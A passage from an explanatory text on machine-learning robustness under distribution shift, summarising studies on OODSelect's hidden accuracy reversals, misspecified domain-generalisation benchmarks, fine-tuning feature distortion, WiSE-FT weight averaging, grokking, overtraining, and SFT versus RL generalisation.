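Few datasets record which examples contain a misleading shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore devised OODSelect, which doesn't need a description of the shortcut. It searches a shifted test set for examples where the relation reverses.

1. Train many different models on the same ID data and measure each one's ID accuracy.
2. Run every model on every OOD example. Record the results in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each example, writing 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
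3. Fix the number of examples to select, S.
4. Search for S examples on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their ID accuracy.
5. Measure the correlation on the selected examples again, using models that played no part in the search.

Here is an invented matrix with three models and eight examples, which combines the first six columns.

| Model | ID accuracy | Examples 1 to 6 | Example 7 | Example 8 | Accuracy on all eight | Accuracy on 7 and 8 |
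|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 2 correct | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| B | 80% | 4 correct | 1 | 0 | 62.5% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 6 correct | 0 | 0 | 75% | 0% |

With S = 2, the search should select examples 7 and 8. Real test sets have far too many possible subsets to try them all, so OODSelect gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

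corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD(s)) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)².

Here acc_OOD(s) is the models' accuracy on the weighted examples, and both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term penalises weights that do not add up to S, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The method finds a subset with a low correlation, though not necessarily the lowest.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset. They used 60% of the models for the search and 20% to choose its settings, and reported correlations for the remaining 20%.

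### What the search found

The table gives the largest subset for each dataset that had a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Shifted data | Number of examples | Correlation on all | Examples selected | Correlation on selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 |
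| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 |

The chest X-rays are the most striking case. The models learned from four collections to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, and the OOD test used a fifth. A separate chart in the same study shows a correlation of 0.86 for all the X-rays and −0.60 for the 55,000 selected ones, a stronger reversal than the −0.46 in the full results. The correlation was about zero for 60,000 X-rays, and it was lower still for subsets smaller than 55,000, down to −0.99 for 30,000.

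On Terra Incognita, the models were trained on images from three camera locations and tested on images from a fourth. The correlation was −0.77 on a selection of 1,000 images. That selection includes bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the images left out include bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight, as in the training data.

PACS is weak evidence. Its correlation of −0.30 has a standard error of 0.17, so the true value could be close to zero, and the subset contains only 6% of the sketches.

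Fewer examples in a subset reverse the relation than its size suggests. An example that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, changes all the scores equally, so the search can add many such examples without losing the negative correlation. Suppose that accuracy on 5,000 X-rays falls from 80% for the model with the lowest ID accuracy to 20% for the one with the highest, and that every model classifies another 25,000 correctly. Accuracy on all 30,000 then falls from 96.7% to 86.7%, and the correlation is about as negative as it was on the 5,000.

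Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst model for 6% to 75% of the new data. Those percentages match the sizes of the selected subsets. The best model may have the lowest accuracy on such a subset and still classify most of the examples in it correctly. At the lower end, a correlation of −0.30 means that ID accuracy accounts for only 9% of the variation between models, which is far too little to predict that the best model will come last.

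### Would any search find such subsets?

A search through thousands of examples will find, by chance, a subset on which the accuracy of the models used in the search correlates negatively with their ID accuracy. Testing the subset on other models guards against this, because a chance pattern should not recur. The correlation should stay negative only if models with higher ID accuracy get some examples wrong more often. No such examples could exist if the models were ordered in Mania and Sra's sense, with better models right wherever worse ones are.

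The test models may still be too similar to the search models, since one group can contain a smaller version of a network in the other. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with two groups that shared no architecture family. The strength of the correlations changed, but the researchers' conclusions did not. Their example is the chest X-rays, which had shown the strongest reversal in the original experiment.

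They also compared the selected subsets with random subsets of the same size. The random subsets had about the same correlation as the full dataset, for example 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays and 0.90 for 1,500 wildlife images, so a smaller sample does not by itself reverse the relation.

Another possibility is that the search simply collects difficult examples. To check this, the team selected the examples that the most models got wrong.

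| Shifted data | Number selected | OODSelect | Hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.26 |
| Online comments | 25,000 | −0.96 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 20,000 | −0.95 | 0.52 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 5,000 | −0.43 | −0.44 |
| Everyday photographs | 250 | −0.27 | −0.25 |

Difficulty clearly does not explain the first three results, but it could explain the last two. The comparison is uninformative for many very small subsets, where the correlation on the hardest examples is exactly zero, probably because no model got any of them right.

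A few unusual models can also produce a negative correlation. Rank correlation is less sensitive to them because it uses only the order of the models. It is still negative for 50,000 chest X-rays (−0.87) and for the online comments (−0.73), confirming the reversal. But it is positive for the largest subsets from hospital 5 (0.28) and PACS (0.35), although Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions are unchanged.

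None of these checks rules out wrong labels in the shifted data. A model that diagnoses a mislabelled X-ray correctly scores zero for it. On a set of mislabelled X-rays, a model that diagnoses 60% correctly would score 40%, and one that diagnoses 90% correctly would score 10%. Better models would therefore score lower even if none of them relied on a shortcut. Mislabelled examples need not be among the hardest either, because weaker models often give the same wrong answer as the label.

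The results are therefore good evidence that averages can hide reversals, especially for chest X-rays and online comments, but weaker evidence that shortcuts cause all the reversals. In a preprint of the study, Salaudeen and colleagues described the positive overall correlation as "often an artifact" of combining different kinds of example, but in the published abstract they write only that it "can be" one.

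### What the selected examples have in common

If a shortcut causes the reversal, the selected examples should share something that people can recognise. We can check this for the chest X-rays because they come with patient records. X-rays with no abnormality made up 39% of the selected subset and 38% of the full set, so the search did not simply pick one class. The subset did differ from the full set in patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices. A group of less common conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set.

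Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest area. The difference between 61% and 68% is only indirect evidence for this. Plotting in-distribution accuracy against accuracy on those patients alone would test it directly.

For three sets of ordinary images, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe how the selected images differed from in-distribution images. The descriptions for the wildlife cameras included frost, motion blur and glare, which are plausible, but those for VLCS, which contains photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, included "x-ray or radiographic". They call this method inconsistent and add that models may use features people cannot perceive, in which case no description would be possible. A developer would then have no way to tell whether the next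 hospital has more of the problem cases.

Unfamiliar appearance does not explain the subsets either. The team selected the OOD images that were least similar to the ID images according to CLIP. The correlations were often still positive, such as 0.52 for ten PACS sketches, and this method never found the reversals that OODSelect did.

### Vision-language models do not show the reversal

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models **zero-shot**, without any training on the ID data. Models with higher ID accuracy were again more accurate on the examples that OODSelect had chosen. These are the lowest correlations they found on each dataset.

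| Dataset | Lowest correlation on selected examples |
|---|---|
| VLCS | 0.62 |
| PACS | 0.78 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.84 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.94 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.00 |

They warn against reading this as evidence that vision-language models resist shortcuts. Because these models were not trained specifically on the ID data, both sets of images may be new to them. Or, since many of the datasets are public, both may have been in their training data. Either way, the comparison does not measure a move from familiar to unfamiliar data.

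If wrong labels were the main cause of the reversals, more accurate vision-language models should also have scored lower on the selected examples. The positive correlations for these models fit better with a shortcut that the other models learned from their particular ID data.

### Is a shortcut that helps on average harmful?

According to Salaudeen and colleagues, Wenzel and colleagues do not consider a correlation spurious if it holds across the shifted data as a whole. On this view, colour is not a spurious feature in the example at the start of this section, because a model that uses it is right more often after the shift and ignoring it would reduce accuracy.

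Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a misleading correlation can be common enough to appear in both the training and the test data. They give the example of the link between occupation and gender, which can bias recommendation systems. A benchmark drawn from the same society will contain the same link, so models that rely on it will appear robust while doing worse for people who do not fit the pattern.

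The disagreement is mostly about which errors count and what data the model will be used on. In the colour example, following colour is the better policy if future pictures have the same mix and all errors are equally bad. It does worse on average once colour misleads in more than 18.75% of pictures, and it always does worse on the pictures where colour misleads. Overall accuracy measures only average performance on the test set's mix of examples.

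### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut working

Averages can hide a harmful shift in part of the data, but a benchmark may also contain too little harmful shift to matter. This could explain a long-standing puzzle in domain generalisation, the field that trains models on data from some sources and tests them on others. Researchers had developed many methods to stop models relying on shortcuts, but *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that careful ordinary training matched the best of them.

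Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks are responsible. If the shortcut still helps after the shift, a method that ignores it has nothing to gain. They call such a benchmark misspecified. (Teney and colleagues use the same word for a problem in training.)

Only a severe enough shift exposes reliance on a shortcut. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, this can happen either when the shortcut's relation to the label reverses or when its signal becomes weak enough compared with its noise.

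A simple example shows how weak is weak enough. Let the label be +1 or −1, and let a core feature and a shortcut each equal the label plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature is right Φ(1) = 84.1% of the time. The best ID classifier adds the two features and is right 92.1% of the time. After the shift, let the shortcut equal r times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of k. The accuracy of the classifier that uses both features becomes

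Φ((1 + r) / √(1 + k²)),

so the shortcut does harm only when (1 + r) / √(1 + k²) is less than 1.

| Shift in the shortcut | Accuracy with both features | Compared with the core feature alone (84.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal falls by 30% (r = 0.7, k = 1) | 88.5% | Better |
| Signal falls by 80% (r = 0.2, k = 1) | 80.2% | Worse |
| Noise doubles (r = 1, k = 2) | 81.4% | Worse |
| Relation reverses (r = −1, k = 1) | 50% | Worse |

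If the noise stays the same, the signal must fall by about 59% before the shortcut does any harm. On a benchmark where the signal falls by less, models score higher if they use the shortcut.

*OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the new data contain features absent from the training data, such as a new style of drawing. In a correlation shift, the relation between a feature and the label changes. Most earlier research used datasets that mainly had diversity shift.

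Coloured MNIST was designed to have a correlation shift. In a common version, colour predicts the label in one direction in two sets of digits, called +90% and +80%, and in the opposite direction in a third, called −90%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) found that standard methods were accurate on the first two sets and poor on the third. Adding a +70% set left a large gap between the worst and typical scores, but adding a −80% set, where the correlation is also reversed, greatly reduced the gap.

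Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on a shortcut. They conclude that accuracy on the line, the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they examined still had this correlation, so they suspect that those datasets are misspecified. For future benchmarks, they suggest looking for real-world events that change the data, such as a pandemic.

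Accuracy on the line is a useful warning that a benchmark may not test for shortcuts, but it is not proof. In the earlier shape-and-colour example, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy among models of different skill even though colour had become badly misleading. A benchmark that shows no line may still be poor, because a small or noisy test set can scatter the points.

OODSelect found reversals in several of the standard datasets. This is compatible with the argument about misspecified benchmarks if these datasets contain some examples where the shortcut misleads, but too few to change the average.

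### Which shifted test sets detect shortcuts?

*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether OOD scores identify the models that rely least on shortcuts. The models answer questions by copying words from a passage, and all were trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for this task.

The team measured five known shortcuts, such as choosing words in the passage that appear close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's held-out questions into those it can solve and those it cannot, and calculated how much a model's accuracy dropped from the first group to the second. They then ranked the models by this drop and by accuracy on each test set. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The last column converts τ into the share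 of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings.

| Test set | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (OOD) | 0.81 | 91% |
| AdversarialQA (OOD) | 0.76 | 88% |
| NewsQA (OOD) | 0.75 | 88% |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 85% |
| SearchQA (OOD) | 0.25 | 63% |
| NaturalQuestions (OOD) | 0.09 | 55% |

The in-distribution score was a much better guide than two of the five out-of-distribution scores. Even a test set that ranks models well overall can rank the best models wrongly. Choosing the model with the best score on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one that relies 23% more on shortcuts.

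One reason is that the OOD datasets contain the same shortcuts. When the team trained a model on each dataset, accuracy dropped by an average of 3.2% for SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, 15.3% for TriviaQA and 16.2% for SearchQA. But shared shortcuts do not explain the whole table, since TriviaQA was one of the worst datasets for training and the best for detecting shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual passage format in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions affects the scores more than shortcuts do.

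The comparison somewhat favours the in-distribution score, because the team measured reliance on shortcuts with SQuAD questions. A model that does well on the questions a shortcut cannot solve gets both a higher SQuAD score and a smaller drop. The five shortcuts also include only those researchers already knew about.

### Does robustness to one shift carry over to another?

Averaging scores from several shifted test sets, like averaging over examples, can hide reversals when a model improves on one set but gets worse on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* measured how often this happens during fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models from three families (OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used up to 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI and tested the checkpoints on seven other datasets.

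Before comparing test sets, the study subtracted from each score the part predicted by in-distribution accuracy. The remainder is called effective robustness, measured here against a curve fitted to checkpoints rather than finished models. The correlation between the remainders on two test sets shows whether checkpoints that score higher than predicted on one also do so on the other.

The correlations between test sets depended on both the model and the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the correlation between SNLI and PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with similar words but often different meanings, was 0.78 for SmolLM 3B and −0.88 for OLMo2 32B. SmolLM's correlations were positive for all 21 pairs of test sets after fine-tuning on MNLI, but after fine-tuning on SNLI, its remainders on MNLI were negatively correlated with those on five of the other six sets. Larger models did not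 have consistently stronger correlations.

Some pairs of datasets had more consistent correlations. HANS and ANLI, both designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues, were positively correlated in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and fine-tuning data, and nearly uncorrelated in the other. PAWS was also designed to mislead models, but its correlations with HANS and ANLI changed sign between models.

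Individual correlations in this study are less reliable than their size suggests. Neighbouring checkpoints from the same run are similar, so they are not fully independent evidence. On some test sets, several models also scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. OPT 30B, for instance, reached 96.1% on SNLI after training on it, but only 49.7% on PAWS. Near 50%, a checkpoint's score may reflect how often it answers "yes" more than how well it understands the sentences.

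The changes of sign still make it unsafe to assume that a checkpoint that does unusually well on one shifted test set will be robust to other shifts. Averaging over several sets does not solve this, because a large gain on one set can hide a loss on another.

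## How robustness changes between checkpoints of one training run

Most of the comparisons so far used finished models. Within a single run, the best OOD score may come earlier than the best ID score. Miller and colleagues trained image classifiers from random weights, and the checkpoints stayed on the linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy. But Teney and colleagues saw OOD accuracy drop during individual training runs on Waterbirds.

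Pretrained models can lose more during fine-tuning because they already have useful features when it begins. Their performance also depends on which checkpoint is chosen. Across 75 fine-tuning runs, *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a median gap of 3.5 percentage points between the best and worst checkpoints of a run.

### Effective robustness appears and then vanishes

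Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and measured their effective robustness after every pass through the data. It rose until partway through fine-tuning, then fell. By the end, it had disappeared on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Networks trained from random weights never had much effective robustness.

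OOD accuracy kept rising in these runs even as effective robustness fell. Andreassen and colleagues' fitted line for CIFAR-10.1 predicts 79.5% OOD accuracy for a model with 90% ID accuracy, and 91.8% for a model with 97%. Suppose a run passes through a checkpoint with 90% ID and 83% OOD accuracy and ends at 97% and 92%. Its effective robustness falls from 3.5 points to 0.2, but its OOD accuracy rises by nine points, so a developer who stopped at the peak of effective robustness would get a model with lower ID and OOD accuracy.

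At its peak, the best of these models correctly classified about 10% of the images that every standard ImageNet model in the comparison got wrong. It also made mistakes on images that weaker models got right, which breaks the ordering that Mania and Sra used to explain the line. By the end of fine-tuning, its predictions had become more like those of the other models.

Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve effective robustness, and none worked. In one test, a network's accuracy on ImageNet, its pretraining task, fell from 69% to 39% during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network still lost its effective robustness, so maintaining accuracy on the pretraining task is not enough to prevent the loss.

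### How fine-tuning distorts good features

**Full fine-tuning**, which changes all of a network's weights, can also lead to lower OOD accuracy itself than **linear probing**, which trains a new last layer and leaves the features unchanged (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022, *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*).

1. The developer puts a new last layer with random weights on top of good pretrained features.
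2. The first predictions are poor, so the errors are large, and gradient descent corrects them by changing the features as well as the last layer.
3. The features change only in directions that occur in the training data. In any direction at right angles to those data, the gradient is zero.
4. The last layer adapts to the changed features. On OOD inputs that use the other directions, it now receives features it was not adapted to.

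In a small example of the effect, the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and the pretrained feature is exactly x₁ + x₂. The last layer multiplies the feature by a number v, which should be 1 but starts at 2. In every training example, x₂ is 0. Linear probing lowers v to 1, which makes the model right on every input. Full fine-tuning with very small steps ends with v at about 1.82 and the feature at 0.55x₁ + x₂, so the output is x₁ + 1.82x₂. This is right for every training example, but when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the model gives 1.82 instead of 1. Stopping early does not help, because v never falls below 1.82 during training.

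If v starts at 1, there is no error to correct, so the feature stays intact. This suggests linear probing first, then full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues tested linear probing, full fine-tuning and this combination on six in-distribution datasets and ten shifted ones.

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
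| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Part of linear probing's out-of-distribution (OOD) advantage over full fine-tuning comes from DomainNet, where models train on sketches and are tested on photographs, paintings and clip art. Linear probing also did better on in-distribution (ID) data there, so that dataset shows no trade-off. Without DomainNet, linear probing's OOD advantage shrinks from 6.9 points to 5.0, and full fine-tuning's ID advantage grows from 2.2 points to 3.7.

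The team also checked whether full fine-tuning had run too long. They chose the checkpoint and learning rate with the best OOD accuracy, which a developer normally could not do. Full fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

The theory applies when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large, so freezing them is not a safe default. On the rebuilt test sets, where the shift is mild, full fine-tuning beat linear probing (92.3% to 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1). *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found the same order across six training domains. Of the seven methods it compared, linear probing had the lowest OOD accuracy (61%) and full fine-tuning the highest (73%), with only a slight decline after training converged.

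Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues argue in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that keeping the weights close to where they started is not enough to prevent **fine-tuning spillover**, meaning changes in a model's behaviour on inputs that the fine-tuning was not about. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and we want to raise its output by 1 on the input (1, 1). The smallest change that does so adds 0.5 to each weight, which also raises the output on (1, 0) by 0.5.

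For more general models, they prove a lower bound on spillover that grows with the square of the "tangent-space overlap", which measures how strongly the weight changes available for fitting the training examples also affect outputs on other inputs. Early stopping and small learning rates keep the weights close to their starting values but do not change the overlap. The theorem covers fine-tuning on a few examples with squared error, and the bound weakens as examples are added. The bound gives only a minimum for how much other outputs change, and the change can be an improvement.

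### Averaging the weights before and after

The trade-off in fine-tuning is partly a product of the method. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then averaged the weights from before and after:

new weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights.

They call the method WiSE-FT. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and the average over five shifted versions of it.

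| Model | ImageNet | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| CLIP with only the last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| CLIP with all layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Equal average of the first and third models' weights (α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Full fine-tuning lowered the score on the shifted data by 4.8 points. A random last layer cannot explain this drop, because CLIP started with a working last layer built from the class names. The averaged model scored higher than either of the two models it combined, on both in-distribution and shifted data.

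One likely reason is that the two models make different mistakes. The original CLIP is more confident on most of the shifted data and the fine-tuned model is more confident on ImageNet, so each tends to have more influence on the combined prediction where it is more accurate. Wortsman and colleagues measured this for models with only the last layer fine-tuned, where averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs. It is more surprising that averaging weights works for whole networks, because the average of two networks trained from different random weights usually does no better than guessing.

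The experiments also show that ID score can be a poor predictor of a fine-tuned model's accuracy on shifted data. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points. Neither regularisation nor choosing a different checkpoint did as well as averaging. However, all the evidence comes from image classification, and the method requires an original model that can already do the task.

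### When OOD accuracy improves late

OOD accuracy sometimes peaks long after ID accuracy. The best-known case is in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). "Grokking" is when a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

One task was to turn statements into questions. "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?", and a model could learn either to move the first auxiliary verb or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. The training sentences fit both rules. Only the main-clause rule works for "The dog that can swim will bark", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The OOD test consisted of sentences for which the two rules give different questions.

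Murty and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch for 300,000 steps. ID accuracy levelled off early, while OOD accuracy kept rising. Stopping based on ID validation accuracy would have left average OOD accuracy below 40% on a question task and below 50% on a task that required choosing the right form of a verb. After all 300,000 steps, the averages reached about 80%, and several networks were almost perfect. Earlier researchers had used ID accuracy to decide when to stop, and concluded that ordinary transformers could not learn the rules these tasks require.

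Longer training did not always lead to the right rule. Among the networks tested, which had between 2 and 10 layers, those of middle depth usually learned it, while the shallowest and deepest rarely did. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) attributes the outcome to the training data rather than to the architecture or the training objective, and describes this kind of generalisation as unstable. The setting is artificial, since the data were designed so that ID accuracy could not distinguish the two rules.

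### Long pretraining can make later fine-tuning worse

Developers of language models also choose how long to pretrain before fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The longer the pretraining, the better the model scored before fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint that had seen 3 trillion tokens (fragments of words) did worse than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion, scoring up to 3% lower on following instructions, the ID task, and about 2% lower on ARC's science questions. The researchers call this **catastrophic overtraining**.

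When the same checkpoints were fine-tuned to answer questions about images, the ID score kept improving with longer pretraining while some OOD scores fell, so a developer tracking only the ID score would have missed the decline.

The public checkpoints all came from one run in which the learning rate was still changing, so they differed in learning rate as well as length of training. To avoid this, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models for various lengths of time and lowered the learning rate to zero in each. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

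Longer pretraining therefore makes a model both better and more fragile. The improvement outweighs the fragility until a turning point, after which the reverse is true. Larger changes to the weights make the turning point come earlier, while gentler fine-tuning delays it but teaches the model less. The team did not see the effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it is unclear where the turning point lies for larger models, or whether they have one.

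### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a pretrained model to reproduce example answers. In **reinforcement learning (RL)**, the model writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that earn a reward, such as for being correct. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using two tasks whose rules changed between training and the OOD test. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use directions such as "left".

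| OOD task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) suggests that a fall from 80.8% to 1.3% happened because the models had learned to ignore instructions that never varied during training. To test this, the study gave models the new rules but scored their answers by the old ones. In most of the cases tested, success was close to the ID level, which means the models could still do the task but were following the old rules.

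Chu and colleagues also compared the methods mainly at the end of training. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tested the checkpoints in between and found that OOD accuracy peaked early in SFT and declined while ID accuracy kept rising. RL then recovered much of the loss but rarely beat the peak. These results are averages for two Qwen 2.5 models trained on mathematics, with OOD tests that included science questions, instruction following and safety. A related study, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), gives an example where the peak came a fifth of the way through SFT.

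| Model | Checkpoint | ID score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Best OOD score during SFT | 59.7 | 55.3 |
| | End of SFT | 62.5 | 51.1 |
| | After RL | 62.9 | 54.6 |
| 3 billion parameters | Best OOD score during SFT | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| | End of SFT | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| | After RL | 50.8 | 43.6 |

The early checkpoint was chosen for its OOD score, which biases that score upward. This bias could account for the checkpoint's 0.6-point lead over RL on the larger model, but it is a less likely explanation for the drops of more than four points by the end of SFT.

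The effect of RL also depends on the checkpoint it starts from. In the card game, RL recovered OOD accuracy only from a middle range of checkpoints, with ID accuracy of roughly 40% to 80%. RL learns from the contrast between good and bad answers, and a model that is nearly always wrong or nearly always right provides little contrast. *WinDOM* (2026), which studied models that locate items on a computer screen, found that starting RL from step 100 of the initial training rather than step 900 led to higher OOD accuracy, but with ID accuracy 3 to 4 points lower. The quality of SFT also matters. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a modified form of SFT that protected OOD accuracy kept most of its advantage after RL.

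Studies disagree on whether to use SFT before RL. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), which trains language models to predict their own behaviour, RL alone did best on OOD tasks, SFT followed by RL came second and SFT alone came last. Much of the gap arose because the SFT models often produced gibberish when a task required a new format. Chu and colleagues, by contrast, needed some SFT to make the model's output format stable enough for RL to work.

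RL can also specialise a model too far. *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025) describes a chest X-ray model that RL improved on the benchmark it was trained for, but which transferred less well than its SFT version to X-rays from another source.

The strongest challenge to the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" is that the comparison was uneven, because RL usually trains on many answers to each question and SFT on only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and evaluating it on twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct answer per question did worse than RL. SFT did almost as well as RL when it received as many correct answers as RL had produced (about 39,000), and about as well when it received the same total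 number of answers (about 138,000, including wrong ones).

The best SFT model did better than RL, but 90% of its training answers came from the model already trained with RL. This shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, but not that it can replace RL. Some of the low SFT scores also look like formatting problems. After SFT on answers from a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would give about 10%.

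### Stopping early or continuing

Two studies from 2026 support opposite advice about how long to continue SFT. For *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models on questions about DNA, RNA and proteins, and tested them on molecular pathways, diseases or species absent from training. On the DNA task, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's ID accuracy rose from about 68% after one pass through the data to 90% after sixteen. Its OOD accuracy peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and fell to 68% after thirty-two. In the RNA experiments, OOD accuracy fell about 18 points from its peak, but that OOD test covered only one disease.

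Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that stopping training early can mean missing later improvements in OOD performance. They trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass, scores on other subjects had barely improved, and some had fallen. After eight passes, accuracy had risen from 37.5% before training to 55.1% on programming problems and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Several OOD scores fell early in training, then recovered and passed their starting level.

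The studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Long worked solutions are hard to imitate, and a model needs many passes over them to learn habits such as checking its own work, which also help in other subjects. An unfamiliar disease may involve different biology, so fitting the old diseases more closely may not help. The strength of the model also matters. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, weaker models copied the length of the solutions but gained little. Poor-quality solutions lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%.

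Stopping early is therefore probably better when a small or weak model is trained on the same narrow examples many times, when the instructions never vary, or when RL will follow. With a fixed total of eight passes, Fesser and colleagues got the best OOD accuracy by using SFT for one to three passes and RL for the rest, though a pass of RL takes more computation. If more data are available, adding them is safer than repeating the old data. On the protein task, going from 4,000 to 20,000 examples in a single pass raised the smaller model's OOD score from 0.11 to 0.22, with no later decline.

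Continuing training makes more sense when a strong model is learning from varied, correct and detailed solutions, or when the ID score has levelled off but the model may not yet have found the right rule. Training can still go too far. When Ren and colleagues doubled both the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and never lowered the rate, scores fell on most tests, including mathematics. Changes in answer length gave some warning. Answers grew longer during the early dip in scores, became shorter as scores recovered, and grew longer again when training had gone too far.

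A developer cannot tell from the ID score alone whether OOD accuracy is rising or falling, because the ID score rose both while the biology models lost OOD accuracy and while the mathematics models gained it. A single OOD score is not enough either, because in the runs where reasoning improved across subjects, the models also became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

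## Whether a higher score means worse learned features

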